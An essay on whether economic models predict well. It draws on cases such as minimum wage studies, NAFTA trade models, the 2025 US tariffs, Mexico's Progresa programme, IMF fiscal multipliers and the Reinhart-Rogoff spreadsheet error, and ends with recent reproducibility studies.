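A minimum wage of $19 eliminates 15 jobs in the competitive market and creates 10 in the town with one employer. The single employer has to pay everyone $19, so hiring one more person no longer means giving the others a raise. But a high enough minimum reduces employment in both cases. Employers can have some of this power to set wages, called monopsony, even in a large city if workers find it hard to change jobs.

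David Card and Alan Krueger made the question of whether minimum wages reduce employment famous in 1994 with a survey of 410 fast-food restaurants. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05, and they found no fall in employment compared with neighbouring Pennsylvania. In 2019, Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues studied 138 increases in US state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016. For each increase, they compared the number of jobs that disappeared below the new minimum with the number that appeared at or just above it. Pay for the affected workers rose by about 7%. Their employment rose by 2.8%, with a standard error of 2.9, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3% to a gain of about 8%.

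Researchers still disagree about what minimum-wage studies show overall. David Neumark and Peter Shirley found in 2022 that about 79% of US studies' preferred estimates were negative, meaning that minimum wages reduced employment. Dube and Ben Zipperer found that in the median study, a 1% rise in affected workers' pay reduced their employment by only 0.13%. Both findings can be true if most effects are negative but small. Studies of California's $20 minimum for large fast-food chains, introduced in April 2024, also disagree. Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer estimated that it reduced fast-food employment by 2.7%, while Denis Sosinskiy and Michael Reich found no loss.

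José Azar and colleagues tested the two models more directly, using data on low-wage retail jobs across the United States. Minimum wages reduced employment where many employers were competing for workers. The losses shrank as the number of employers fell, and in the most concentrated markets employment appeared to rise. Overall, the evidence supports the prediction that moderate minimum wage increases eliminate few jobs, but it is a poor basis for predicting the effects of increases much larger than those in the data.

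3:16 AM's *There Is No General Money Problem In Economics*, another reply to Rosenberg, argues that models consistent with the same basic theory can make different predictions, so economists must use judgement to choose the one that fits the situation. This describes the minimum wage debate well. However, if economists choose the model only after seeing the result, they can explain any result without having predicted it. Azar and colleagues' work is more useful because economists can count the employers in a town, and so choose a model, before the minimum wage goes up.

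### Friedman's case for ignoring realism

In 1946, Richard Lester published a survey that asked manufacturers in the American South how they decided how many people to employ. They mostly answered that demand for their products mattered much more than wages. Lester took this as evidence against the standard theory, which assumes that firms weigh the cost of each worker against the worker's output.

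Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, rejected this way of testing a theory. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The purpose of a theory is to predict things that nobody has yet observed. These may include past events that nobody has checked.
2. A good theory explains a lot with a little, so it must leave out most of what is going on. Its assumptions are therefore always false as descriptions.
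3. What matters is whether the assumptions are close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand.
4. The only way to find that out is to see whether the theory predicts accurately enough.

Friedman concluded that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the things it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. For example, we can predict an expert billiards player's shots well by assuming that he works out the angles with complicated formulas, even though he doesn't. Firms may likewise behave as if they calculated the most profitable price, because those that stray too far from it go out of business. Friedman thought that asking businesspeople how they make decisions was about as useful as asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

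The first premise is controversial, since many economists also want to understand why something happens. The second is true, but it doesn't follow that every false assumption is harmless, because a model that has to leave out most details can still be wrong about the ones it includes.

Friedman's standard is also demanding. In a 2013 New York Times article that Transcend reposted, Rosenberg and Tyler Curtain, who thought economics had little predictive power, found it ironic that economists had adopted predictive power as the only thing that matters.

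### Looking under the hood

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, argues against the fourth premise by comparing a theory to a used car. A buyer wants a car that drives well, and a road test is direct evidence of that. The engine is still worth checking, because the road test shows only how the car drove on one day and one set of roads. A worn belt under the hood is evidence about how the car will do on a long trip next winter.

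Hausman argues that when we know how well a theory did in some past cases and want to use it in a new one, its assumptions are evidence about whether it will keep working. They would not matter for prediction if we already knew that all the theory's predictions were correct, including those about the future, but then we wouldn't need to test it. The competitive model, for example, assumes that many employers compete. Someone who had seen it succeed in big cities and ignored that assumption when applying it to a town with one large employer would get the sign wrong. The statistical models that Lucas criticised failed for a similar reason when policy changed.

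The best defence of Friedman is that he thought economists should specify when a theory works, rather than apply it everywhere, and that its assumptions can help them do this. On this reading, the rule "use the competitive model where many employers compete" is part of the theory, and Azar and colleagues tested it by its predictions, as Friedman wanted.

He also had a good point that you can't tell whether an unrealistic assumption matters just by looking at it. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the people in a double auction with computer programs that made random bids and offers, with only a rule against trading at a loss. The programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. A critic who had rejected the theory of competitive markets because real traders aren't clever enough would have been worrying about the wrong thing.

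But Hausman is right about new conditions, which people who rely on economics papers usually face. Friedman's test is hard to apply to a policy that nobody has tried, because there are no results to compare with the prediction. A reader can still identify which assumptions would reverse the prediction if they were false, and check those. Later evidence also supports Lester's manufacturers more than Friedman might have expected. They said that wages had little effect on how many people they employed, which seems roughly true for moderate increases in the minimum wage.

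### How much of the predictable part a model captures

Friedman wanted predictions to be accurate enough, but it is often unclear how accurate they could possibly be. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose a way to measure this. Like the skill score for forecasts, their measure compares a model with a naive rule. It also compares the model with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information:

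*completeness = (naive error − model's error) ÷ (naive error − lowest achievable error)*

A model that does no better than the naive rule scores 0%, and one that captures everything predictable scores 100%.

Their first example uses 50 simple lotteries, such as a given chance of winning one sum and otherwise getting another. In an earlier experiment, 179 students in Zurich had stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each lottery. The naive rule predicts that people value a lottery at its average payout. The economic model is cumulative prospect theory, in which people treat gains and losses differently and misjudge probabilities. To estimate the lowest achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues took the average answer for each lottery in one part of the data and used it to predict the answers in the rest. The mean squared errors were 103.81 for the naive rule, 68.43 for prospect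 theory and 65.58 for the averages, so

completeness = (103.81 − 68.43) ÷ (103.81 − 65.58) = 35.38 ÷ 38.23, or about 92%.

No model that uses only a lottery's prizes and probabilities could have done much better than an error of 68.43, because students gave different answers to the same lottery. To improve the predictions, researchers would need to know something about the students. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted them into three groups by their answers to a few of the lotteries, the lowest achievable error fell to 55.45.

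| What the model predicts | Naive error | Model's error | Lowest achievable error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value people put on a lottery | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| First move in a game, set A | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| First move in a game, set B | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| First move in a game, set C | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Next "coin flip" a person invents | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

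The second problem is to predict which of three actions people choose the first time they play a game, and the error is the share of wrong predictions. The model assumes that some players choose at random and that others respond to less sophisticated players. It did best in set C, where one action is clearly the best reply to an opponent who chooses at random. In set A, no action is always worse than another. In set B, the players could together earn much more than they would by following the model's reasoning. The model was wrong less often in set B than in set A, but captured the same share of what was predictable.

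In the third problem, people tried to invent sequences of eight coin flips that looked random, and the model had to predict the last flip from the first seven. The best model uses people's tendency to switch between heads and tails too often, but it reduced the error by only 0.0008. Even the best possible prediction would have reduced it by only 0.0059, so the model's score, the share of the possible reduction it achieved, was 14%. These sequences contain more of a pattern than economists have explained.

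A model may score high on completeness only because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore adds a measure of restrictiveness, based on how badly the model fits artificial data. A good model fits real behaviour well but fits most artificial data badly. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) finds an apparent trade-off, in which more restrictive models tend to be less complete.

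Completeness also scores a model by its best-fitting version, which researchers find using data from the same setting. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes an alternative that lowers a theory's score if the theory puts a lot of weight on predictions that fit badly. This more closely matches the situation of someone who has to make a prediction before any local data exist.

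The measure is hardest to use for national economies, where economists most need it, because estimating the lowest achievable error directly takes many observations of the same situation. Researchers can usually get these only in a laboratory. The scores also apply only to the data and information that researchers used. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of predicting the effect of a sales tax from data in which only firms had changed prices. Customers might resent a price increase from the government more or less than one from a shop, and even a model that was 100% complete for the old data could not show which.

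## Predictions of policy effects compared with what happened

Economists' predictions of policy effects have had mixed success so far. The models used before the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) got its effects on trade badly wrong, but a model estimated from Mexican families who had never received a school subsidy predicted the subsidy's effects quite well.

### How a structural model produces a number

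Suppose a government has occasionally sent families a one-off $1,000 rebate, and economists have found that families spend an average of $550 of it in the first year. The government now plans to send $1,000 every year for five years, which it has never done before, and wants to know how much more families will spend in the first year.

A simple statistical rule, that families spend 55 cents of each dollar of rebate, gives $550 again. An economist with a structural model would start from what families want and what they can afford. Suppose that some families spend whatever they receive at once, perhaps because they are short of cash, and that the others plan ahead and spread any extra money evenly over ten years. The economist then takes two steps:

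1. Use past behaviour to estimate what the model leaves open, which here is the share of families who plan ahead. Planners spend $100 of a one-off rebate in the first year and the other families spend all $1,000. The average was $550, so half the families must be planners (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 550).
2. Work out what the same families would do under the new policy. Planners now expect $5,000 in total, so they spend $500 a year. The others still spend $1,000. The average is $750.

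The statistical rule fails because the 55 cents depended on the old policy, under which every rebate was a one-off. The new policy changes what families expect, and so how much they spend. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's argument against the older statistical models. Lucas wanted economists to model things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and firms' technology.

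The critique doesn't show that $750 is right. If families doubt that the government will keep paying, planners will treat the first payment as a one-off, and $550 will be the better prediction. There may also be more than two kinds of family, and the economist can't detect this from data on one-off rebates, because a model with two kinds can match any average between $100 and $1,000 if the economist adjusts the share of planners.

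Economists predict the effects of trade policy in a similar way but on a much larger scale. They use applied general equilibrium models, which describe the buyers and producers in many industries and solve for the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. They choose the model's parameters so that it reproduces the trade and output of a base year. They then change the tariffs, solve the model again and report the difference.

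Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2025), in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test*, point out that trade economists now usually give their models enough free parameters to match existing data exactly. A perfect match is therefore no evidence that a model's predictions are right. Friedman's advice to judge a theory by its predictions is especially useful for these models, although economists can follow it only after the policy has taken effect.

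### Trade after NAFTA

NAFTA began removing tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico in 1994. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, compared the results with the predictions of three of the most prominent models. He found that they "drastically underestimated" the effect on trade and missed much of how the effects varied across industries.

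*The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform* (Kehoe, 2014) gives detailed figures for one of these models, by Horacio Sobarzo. The table shows some of the figures for growth in Mexico's imports from the other two countries between 1989 and 2009, relative to the size of Mexico's economy. The last column comes from a method that Kehoe and two colleagues developed later.

| Industry | Actual growth (%) | Sobarzo's model (%) | Later method (%) |
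|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 218.5 | −2.7 | 115.9 |
| Food | 128.8 | −5.0 | 94.7 |
| Metal products | 94.8 | 9.5 | 90.9 |
| Iron and steel | 92.0 | 17.7 | 115.7 |
| Mining | 79.4 | 13.2 | 97.3 |
| Leather | 60.0 | −0.4 | 245.5 |
| Wood | 2.9 | 11.7 | 65.6 |
| Correlation with actual growth, all 21 industries | | −0.12 | 0.47 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the model's predictions rose and fell exactly in line with actual growth across industries, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation for Sobarzo's model was −0.12, so it was of no use for telling which industries would grow most.

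Kehoe blames the way these models treat goods that countries hardly traded before. In the models, a lower tariff makes a good cheaper, and imports of it grow by some percentage. If the price falls by 10% and the elasticity is 3, imports grow by about 30%. A good with $100 million of imports gains $30 million, one with $10,000 gains $3,000, and one with none gains nothing. The models therefore predicted that nearly all the growth would come from goods that the countries already traded heavily.

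Much of the growth was in other goods. Cars, for example, made up less than 1% of Mexico's exports to Canada before the agreement and then surged, according to an Economist article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Can macromodels and simulations be trusted?* (2006).

Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl (2015), in *Using the new products margin to predict the industry-level impact*, predicted that an industry would grow more if little-traded products made up more of its trade. They ranked about 1,800 products by how much two countries had traded them in 1989–91, and counted as little-traded the lowest-ranked products that together made up a tenth of trade. For Canada's exports to Mexico there were 1,326 of these, while the six most heavily traded products made up another tenth. The correlations between predicted and actual growth ranged from 0.19 for Mexico's exports to the United States to 0.55 for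 Canada's exports to Mexico.

This is an improvement, but Kehoe and his colleagues designed the method after they knew what had gone wrong, so its success with NAFTA is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be. Kehoe also concedes that the method has no theory behind it. It identifies industries likely to grow but doesn't explain why, and it is less reliable for single products. For example, scissors and wrenches were both little-traded metal products, but Mexico's imports of scissors and blades grew by 175% while its imports of wrenches and spanners fell by 2.5%.

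Other economists doubt that the models lacked a mechanism. Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015), in *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*, put mostly pre-NAFTA data into newer models. One model, which allows producers within an industry to differ in productivity, predicted that trade among the three countries would grow by 25.9% as a share of their total trade, and the actual figure was 26.1%. A more conventional model, GTAP, also did well when the economists set every elasticity to 8, but it predicted far too little growth when they set them to 3. The original modellers may therefore have gone wrong partly by underestimating how strongly buyers respond to prices.

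Kehoe said in 2014 that newer models of this kind were unlikely to be more helpful than those of the 1990s. Fox and his colleagues' results count against that, but the researchers had the benefit of hindsight. The elasticity of 8 follows a paper published in 2002, and their figures for barriers other than tariffs came from around 2000 because they had no earlier ones. All their models made large errors for trade between Canada and Mexico, which supports Kehoe's diagnosis because that trade had been very small before the agreement.

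### Spain's entry into the European Community

An earlier model that Kehoe helped build did much better. It modelled the reform Spain made when it joined the European Community in 1986, which replaced a complicated set of sales taxes with a value-added tax and cut tariffs. Kehoe, Polo and Sancho (1995), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of an Applied General Equilibrium Model*, report that the model predicted changes in relative prices and in the use of resources well, particularly once they included other shocks that hit Spain that year, such as a large fall in the price of oil.

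Kehoe's later figures show how much the other shocks mattered:

| What the model predicts | Correlation with data, tax and tariff changes only | Other shocks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices, by type of good | −0.08 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Public finances, by type of revenue | 0.99 | −0.70 | 0.92 |

With only the reform included, the model predicted that transport would become 2.6% more expensive relative to other things, but it became 4% cheaper. With the other shocks included, the model showed a 6.2% fall. The original prediction was useless as an unconditional forecast of prices, though it may still have been right about the effect of the taxes.

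The price results are weak evidence of this, however, because the other shocks alone produce a correlation of 0.87. The results for public finances are better evidence because they come mostly from the reform. Even there, the model predicted the pattern of changes more accurately than their size. It predicted that revenue from indirect taxes would rise by 3.3% of GDP and revenue from tariffs would fall by 0.8%. The actual changes were 2.4% and 0.6%, so both predictions were about 40% too large.

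### Separating a policy from everything else

Adão and his colleagues developed a test for this problem. Suppose a model predicts that a new 10% tariff will raise the prices of taxed goods by 10% and leave other prices alone, but taxed goods become 25% more expensive and untaxed goods 15%. Subtracting the predicted changes from the actual ones leaves 15 percentage points for both groups. Something else, such as higher wages, may have raised all prices by that amount, and the model may still have been exactly right about the tariff.

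If taxed goods had become only 20% more expensive, the remainder would have been 10% for taxed goods and 15% for untaxed ones, which would mean the model had overstated the effect of the tariff. The test therefore checks whether the model's errors are related to the tariffs. It relies on the tariffs being unrelated to other causes of price changes. If a government had taxed mainly goods that were already becoming cheaper, the test would wrongly count that fall in price as an error in the model.

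Adão and colleagues applied the test to the trade war of 2018, in which the United States raised tariffs and China and other countries retaliated. Pablo Fajgelbaum and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the trade war cost the United States $7.2 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. Their model also predicts changes in import and export prices and in tariff revenue for each product. Across 24,193 of these outcomes, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was only 0.04.

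The new test did not reject the model's predictions, although the low correlation is a very poor result by the usual standards. The model's estimated average error was 0.15% of GDP, with a standard error of 0.23, so chance could easily account for it. The correlation was low mostly because tariffs caused only a small part of that year's price changes. In some of the economists' simulations, the correlation rose even as the model's predictions got worse, because the true effect of the tariffs was larger and so explained more of the price changes.

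Two standard errors on either side of 0.15% gives a range from about −0.3% to 0.6% of GDP. The predicted loss was 0.04%, so the test cannot show whether the trade war slightly hurt or helped the United States. It is more useful as evidence against a large effect on national income. The economists also checked export prices, import prices and tariff revenue separately, and rejected some of the model's predictions.

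Kehoe's test of the NAFTA models compared their predictions with everything that happened over two decades, including a Mexican currency crisis, so some of the models' apparent error came from events unrelated to NAFTA. But a few unrelated shocks to Mexico wouldn't explain why, in almost every pair of countries for which Kehoe and Kim Ruhl could find data, trade grew disproportionately in goods that the two countries had barely traded before.

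### The 2025 tariffs

The American tariffs of 2025 were much larger than those of 2018, and the government kept changing them. On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced new tariffs on nearly every country. The Budget Lab at Yale University estimated that all the tariffs announced so far that year would bring the average tariff to 22.5%, raise consumer prices by 2.3% and reduce growth in 2025 by 0.9 percentage points. The bank JPMorgan put the chance of a recession at 60%. But according to the Cato Institute's *No Golden Age*, which is critical of the tariffs, many economists doubted from the start that the tariffs would set off an inflationary spiral.

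The US economy did better in 2025 than most economists had feared. Frankel (2025), in *Why didn’t Trump’s tariffs crash the economy in 2025?*, notes that inflation was 2.7% in the year to November, the same as at the end of 2024. Unemployment rose from 4.1% to 4.6%, and there was no recession.

Part of the reason is that what the predictions assumed did not happen. Trump postponed many of the tariffs, exempted many goods from Canada and Mexico, and in November removed tariffs on coffee, beef and some other foods. Other countries also retaliated less than economists had feared. By the end of the year the official average tariff was about 18%, up from 2%, but importers were paying less than that. Conversable Economist's *Tariffs and Inflation* (2026) puts the rate at about 10% after exceptions and delays.

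Scaling the Budget Lab's estimate in proportion to the rise in tariffs gives a rough idea of how much this explains:

| | Average tariff | Effect on consumer prices |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab estimate, April 2025 | 22.5% | 2.3% |
| Scaled to the official rate at the end of 2025 | 18% | 1.8% |
| Scaled to the rate importers paid | 10% | 0.9% |
| Effect measured in shops | | 0.7% |

The 0.7% figure comes from Alberto Cavallo and colleagues, whose work Frankel summarises. They tracked the prices of thousands of goods at large American retailers to estimate how much tariffs had raised overall consumer prices. If 10% is the right tariff to use, most of the gap between 2.3% and 0.7% arose because the tariff differed from the one the prediction assumed. If 18% is right, most of it was model error. The answer is probably in between, because importers lowered their tariff bills partly by switching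 to suppliers in countries with lower tariffs, and a good model should predict that.

The simplest models also assumed that shops would pass on the whole cost of the tariffs. Conversable Economist calculates that if imports are 14% of the economy and tariffs average 10%, prices should rise by 1.4%, and suggests that prices rose by roughly that much. Cavallo's estimate is half as large. Foreign exporters did not cut their prices to make up the difference. Frankel says that American firms sold goods they had stockpiled before the tariffs and then accepted lower profits. The Cato Institute reports that consumers paid about 43% of the increase in the cost of imported goods, and 43% of 1.4% is 0.6%, close to Cavallo's estimate.

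Some of the effect of tariffs on prices came late. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026) estimate in *How Fast Do Tariffs Pass Through into Consumer Prices?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, that tariffs had added 2.9 percentage points to annual consumer goods inflation by February 2026. They think goods prices would have fallen slightly without tariffs. Brown (2026) reports in *Tariffs can keep pushing up goods prices for a year* that the three researchers found the effects can take up to a year to emerge. The end of 2025 was therefore too early to conclude that economists had been wrong about prices. The effect on overall inflation was much smaller than 2.9 points because most household spending goes on services.

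The condition changed again on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them. Other tariffs remained. *Behind Stable July CPI* (Cloud Y, 2026) describes one set of tariff effects fading from goods prices that summer as another began.

The prediction about output is harder to judge than the one about prices, because economists can compare the prices of goods that faced high and low tariffs, but they have no American economy without the tariffs to compare with the actual one. Growth fell from 2.8% in 2024 to about 2% in 2025, which looks close to the 0.9 points the Budget Lab predicted. But the tariffs were lower than the Budget Lab had assumed, and heavy investment in artificial intelligence was raising growth. Several key indicators weakened further in 2026, according to the Center on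 Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Economy* (2026). Economists would expect this if the damage from the tariffs was delayed, but it could have other causes.

### School payments in Mexico

Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin had a cleaner test, because the policy they studied was part of a randomised experiment. In the late 1990s the Mexican government's Progresa programme began paying poor rural families to keep their children in school. The government chose 320 of 506 villages at random to receive the payments first. In a 2006 paper, Todd and Wolpin estimated a structural model without using data on families who had received the payments, and then predicted how families in the 320 villages would respond.

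None of the families in their data had ever received a school subsidy, so, much as in the earlier example of tuition, they used a different cost of schooling that did vary, the wages that children could earn. Suppose a family has 1,000 pesos a month from other sources, its child could earn 400, and the programme pays 250 if the child goes to school. The family then has 1,250 pesos if the child studies and 1,400 if the child works. A family with 1,250 pesos from other sources, no subsidy and a child who could earn 150 faces exactly the same choice:

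*income if the child studies: 1,000 + 250 = 1,250*  
*income if the child works: 1,000 + 400 = 1,250 + 150 = 1,400*

Wages and incomes varied among families without the subsidy, so economists could use those families to predict the effect of paying it. Todd and Wolpin's full model also included parents' decisions each year about having children and sending each child to school or work. Its predictions were close to the experimental results. This is good evidence that data on families without the subsidy could be used to predict how families would respond to it, at least in similar villages over a year or two.

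The model also predicted that children who received the payments throughout their school years would complete about half a year more schooling. Researchers could not check this directly with the experiment, because the government extended the programme to the other 186 villages after about two years. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to look for a better policy. Nearly all children attended the early grades anyway, and the model predicted that moving money from those grades to later ones would increase schooling further at about the same cost. Comparing the two groups of villages could not have produced this estimate, because nobody had tried that payment schedule.

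Other researchers had already published results from the experiment, so the test was not quite a prediction in advance. But Todd and Wolpin did not fit their model to the treated families' behaviour, which makes this a much stronger test than checking the model against the data used to build it.

### Spending cuts in Europe

Forecasts can also contain hidden predictions about the effects of policy. To forecast growth in a country whose government plans to cut spending, an economist has to assume a fiscal multiplier, meaning how much output changes for each dollar change in government spending or taxes. If a cut worth 1% of GDP lowers output by 0.5%, the multiplier is 0.5.

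After the global financial crisis, many European governments cut spending and raised taxes, and growth was often worse than forecast. In 2013 Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the IMF, and Daniel Leigh examined whether forecasters had used the wrong multiplier. They took the IMF's forecasts from spring 2010 for 26 European economies and compared the errors in growth over 2010–11 with the size of the cuts and tax rises that governments were then planning. The relationship was roughly:

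*growth minus forecast growth = 0.8 − 1.1 × planned cuts and tax rises (% of GDP)*

If forecasters had used the right multiplier on average, their errors would have been unrelated to planned cuts and tax rises, and the coefficient would have been close to zero instead of 1.1 (standard error about 0.26). A coefficient of 1.1 means that a country planning cuts and tax rises of 3% of GDP did about 3.3 percentage points worse relative to its forecast, on average, than a country planning none. Blanchard and Leigh thought forecasters had typically assumed a multiplier of about 0.5, so the true multiplier early in the crisis may have been about 1.5.

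Like the test by Adão and colleagues, this one checks whether the errors are related to the policy. It has the same weakness, because the governments in the most trouble made the deepest cuts, and trouble can reduce growth by itself. The European Commission argued that rising borrowing costs explained much of the pattern. Blanchard and Leigh found that the pattern remained when they allowed for government debt, banking crises and several other differences between countries. Ruling out every such difference is hard with 26 countries, but the simplest explanation is that forecasters had underestimated the multiplier.

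The likely reason is close to the Lucas critique. In normal times a central bank can cut interest rates when a government cuts spending, which offsets some of the lost demand. In 2010 interest rates were already near zero in much of Europe, so a multiplier estimated in normal times was probably too small. The relationship was weaker in forecasts for later years, perhaps because forecasters learned from their mistake or because multipliers fell as the crisis eased.

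### Abortion and crime

John Donohue and Steven Levitt argued in 2001 that the legalisation of abortion in the United States in the early 1970s had reduced crime in the 1990s. They reasoned that fewer children were born into circumstances that make crime more likely, and that the effect appeared when those children would have reached their late teens. They also predicted that, all else equal, legalised abortion would reduce crime by about another 1% a year over the next two decades, as people born after legalisation made up more of the population.

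Economists rarely publish a numerical prediction two decades ahead and return to check it, but John Donohue and Steven Levitt did. In 2020 they repeated their 2001 analysis on the data that had appeared since. They estimated that legalized abortion had reduced crime by 17.5% between 1998 and 2014, or about 1% a year, as they had predicted.

However, nobody can directly observe how much crime fell because of abortion. Donohue and Levitt estimated it in 2020 much as they had in 2001, by comparing states that had high abortion rates after legalisation with states that had low ones. The new data make it unlikely that the original pattern was due to chance. Critics object that something else about the high-abortion states could have caused crime to fall there in both periods. For example, the crack cocaine epidemic might have hit those states earlier, so they recovered from it earlier. The removal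 of lead from petrol is another possible cause, since lead can harm children's brains. Jessica Wolpaw Reyes estimated in 2007 that it explained about half of the fall in violent crime in the 1990s.

The size of the estimate is also a reason for caution. Violent crime fell by about 50% between 1991 and 2014, and Donohue and Levitt attribute a 47% fall to abortion. In 2004 Levitt had also credited more police, more prisoners and the decline of crack. These explanations can all be right only if other things were pushing crime up. The successful prediction should raise our confidence in the theory, but less than if the competing explanations had predicted something different.

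### What separates the successes from the failures

The more successful predictions relied on economists having already observed similar behaviour. Mexican parents were already choosing between school and wages, and Spanish consumers already paid indirect taxes. The NAFTA modellers had to predict trade in goods that hardly anyone had traded, and the IMF had little recent experience of large spending cuts with interest rates near zero. Both groups assumed that people would respond about as strongly as they had before, but the response was larger.

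The outcomes also differed in how directly the policy affected them. A value-added tax changes tax revenue almost by definition, and a payment for attending school directly affects the decision to attend. National output depends on so many other things that it may be hard to tell afterwards whether a prediction of a policy's effect was accurate. For the 2025 tariffs, economists can say more about the price of imported goods than about growth.

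These cases are a poor guide to how often such predictions succeed, because nobody chose them at random. Kehoe helped to build the Spanish model that he later praised, and Donohue and Levitt evaluated their own prediction. Blanchard and Leigh, by contrast, investigated forecasts that had visibly gone wrong. Economists may be more willing to check a prediction that they expect to confirm, or one whose failure would make an interesting paper, and it's unclear which tendency is stronger. Nobody checks most predictions. Twelve years after NAFTA, The Economist complained that economists had shown little interest in revisiting their predictions about it. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to collect predictions before the policies took effect, check whether the government did what each prediction assumed, and then score every prediction.

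## Whether the same data give the same result again

George Osborne, the British finance minister who cut public spending after the global financial crisis, often cited *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. In 2013 other economists found that a formula in the paper's spreadsheet had left out five countries. The error became one of the best known in economics, but most of the difference between the original and corrected figures came from choices about which years to include and how to average the data.

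### Debt and growth

Reinhart and Rogoff studied 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 and grouped each country's years by government debt as a share of GDP. Growth averaged 4.1% a year when debt was below 30% of GDP, 2.8% when it was between 30% and 90%, and −0.1% when it was above 90%. Median growth fell less sharply, from 2.9% with debt of 60–90% to 1.6% with debt above 90%.

In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013), Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin explain that they could not reproduce these figures from the data Reinhart and Rogoff had posted online, because the files did not show exactly which series and years the two had used. Reinhart and Rogoff then sent them the working spreadsheet. Herndon and his colleagues found three kinds of problem in it:

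- A formula averaged 15 rows instead of 20, which dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. There was also a copying mistake, which turned New Zealand's growth of −7.6% into −7.9%.
- The calculation left out several years just after the Second World War in which Australia, Canada and New Zealand had debts above 90% of GDP. New Zealand's economy grew quickly in three of its four missing years. The only high-debt year left for New Zealand was 1951, when output fell by 7.6%.
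- Reinhart and Rogoff averaged growth within each country first and then averaged the countries. New Zealand's one bad year therefore counted as much as 19 years in Britain, where growth averaged 2.4%.

| Version of the calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| As published | −0.1% |
| Spreadsheet mistakes corrected | 0.3% |
| Mistakes corrected and missing years restored | 1.9% |
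| Mistakes corrected and every year counted equally | 1.9% |
| All three changes | 2.2% |

Correcting the mistakes accounts for only 0.4 of the 2.3 percentage points between the first and last rows. The rest depends on choices that Reinhart and Rogoff defended. In *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they admitted the formula error but said they had only just added the early New Zealand data and had not yet checked its quality. That is a reasonable ground for leaving the data out, but they should have told readers. Herndon and colleagues also point out that the calculation kept the United States in 1946–49, when its economy was shrinking as the war effort wound down.

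Reinhart and Rogoff defended their averaging by replying that counting every year equally would let a few countries with long periods of high debt, such as Greece and Japan, dominate the result. They have a point, which Herndon and his colleagues partly concede. Nineteen similar years in a row in one country provide less evidence than 19 independent years, but surely more than one year, so the best weighting is probably somewhere between counting every year equally and counting every country equally.

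In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) later recalculated average growth for debt above 90% of GDP and got 2.0% or 1.0%, depending on which historical series they used for New Zealand. The corresponding medians were 2.5% and 1.9%, compared with 2.9% for debt of 60–90%. Herndon and his colleagues mention only the 2.5%, which makes the drop look small. With the other series, the median drops by a full percentage point, about what Reinhart and Rogoff had said in 2010.

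In Herndon and his colleagues' own figures, average growth still falls from 3.2% with debt of 60–90% of GDP to 2.2% above that. Reinhart and Rogoff note that periods of high debt last 23 years on average, and growing one percentage point slower for that long would leave output about 20% lower than it would otherwise have been. But the figures don't support the claim that growth collapses once debt passes 90%. When Herndon and his colleagues split the highest group in two, growth declined gradually, averaging 2.4% with debt of 90–120% and 1.6% above 120%. These averages also don't show that debt causes slow growth, since recessions push debt up too.

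### How often papers are reproducible

Economists used to have great difficulty reproducing each other's results. In a 2015 study of 67 papers from 13 journals, Andrew Chang and Phillip Li reproduced the main findings of only 22 (33%) without help. Excluding eight papers that used confidential data or software they did not have, they reproduced 29 of 59 (49%) with help from the original researchers. The most common reason for failure was missing data or code.

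A larger, more recent project, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), drew a random sample of 600 social science papers published from 2009 to 2018, including 102 in economics or finance. The team could get the authors' data for only 40 of the 102, and completed tests on 33 economics papers. According to the accepted manuscript, 67% of these were exactly reproducible and 72.5% were at least approximately reproducible, meaning that effects came within 15% of the original and p-values within 0.05. Because so few papers were tested, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 58% to 86%.

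Miske and colleagues confirmed the results of only about 24 of the 102 economics papers. Most of the other 78 were never tested, and those that failed may still be correct. According to WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a summary of the project, 77% of papers across all fields were exactly reproducible when the researchers had both data and code. When they had to rebuild the dataset from its original source, such as a census, the figure was about 11%. Many of those failures probably happened because the paper did not describe every step, not because its result was false.

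Abel Brodeur and colleagues report a higher rate in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*. They organised teams to check 110 papers, 79 of them in economics, published in 12 leading journals in 2022 and 2023. All the journals require authors to share data and code. The teams reproduced about 85% of the results. They could fix small problems such as broken file paths, so the other 15% failed because data or code were missing, the code did not run, or it gave different numbers.

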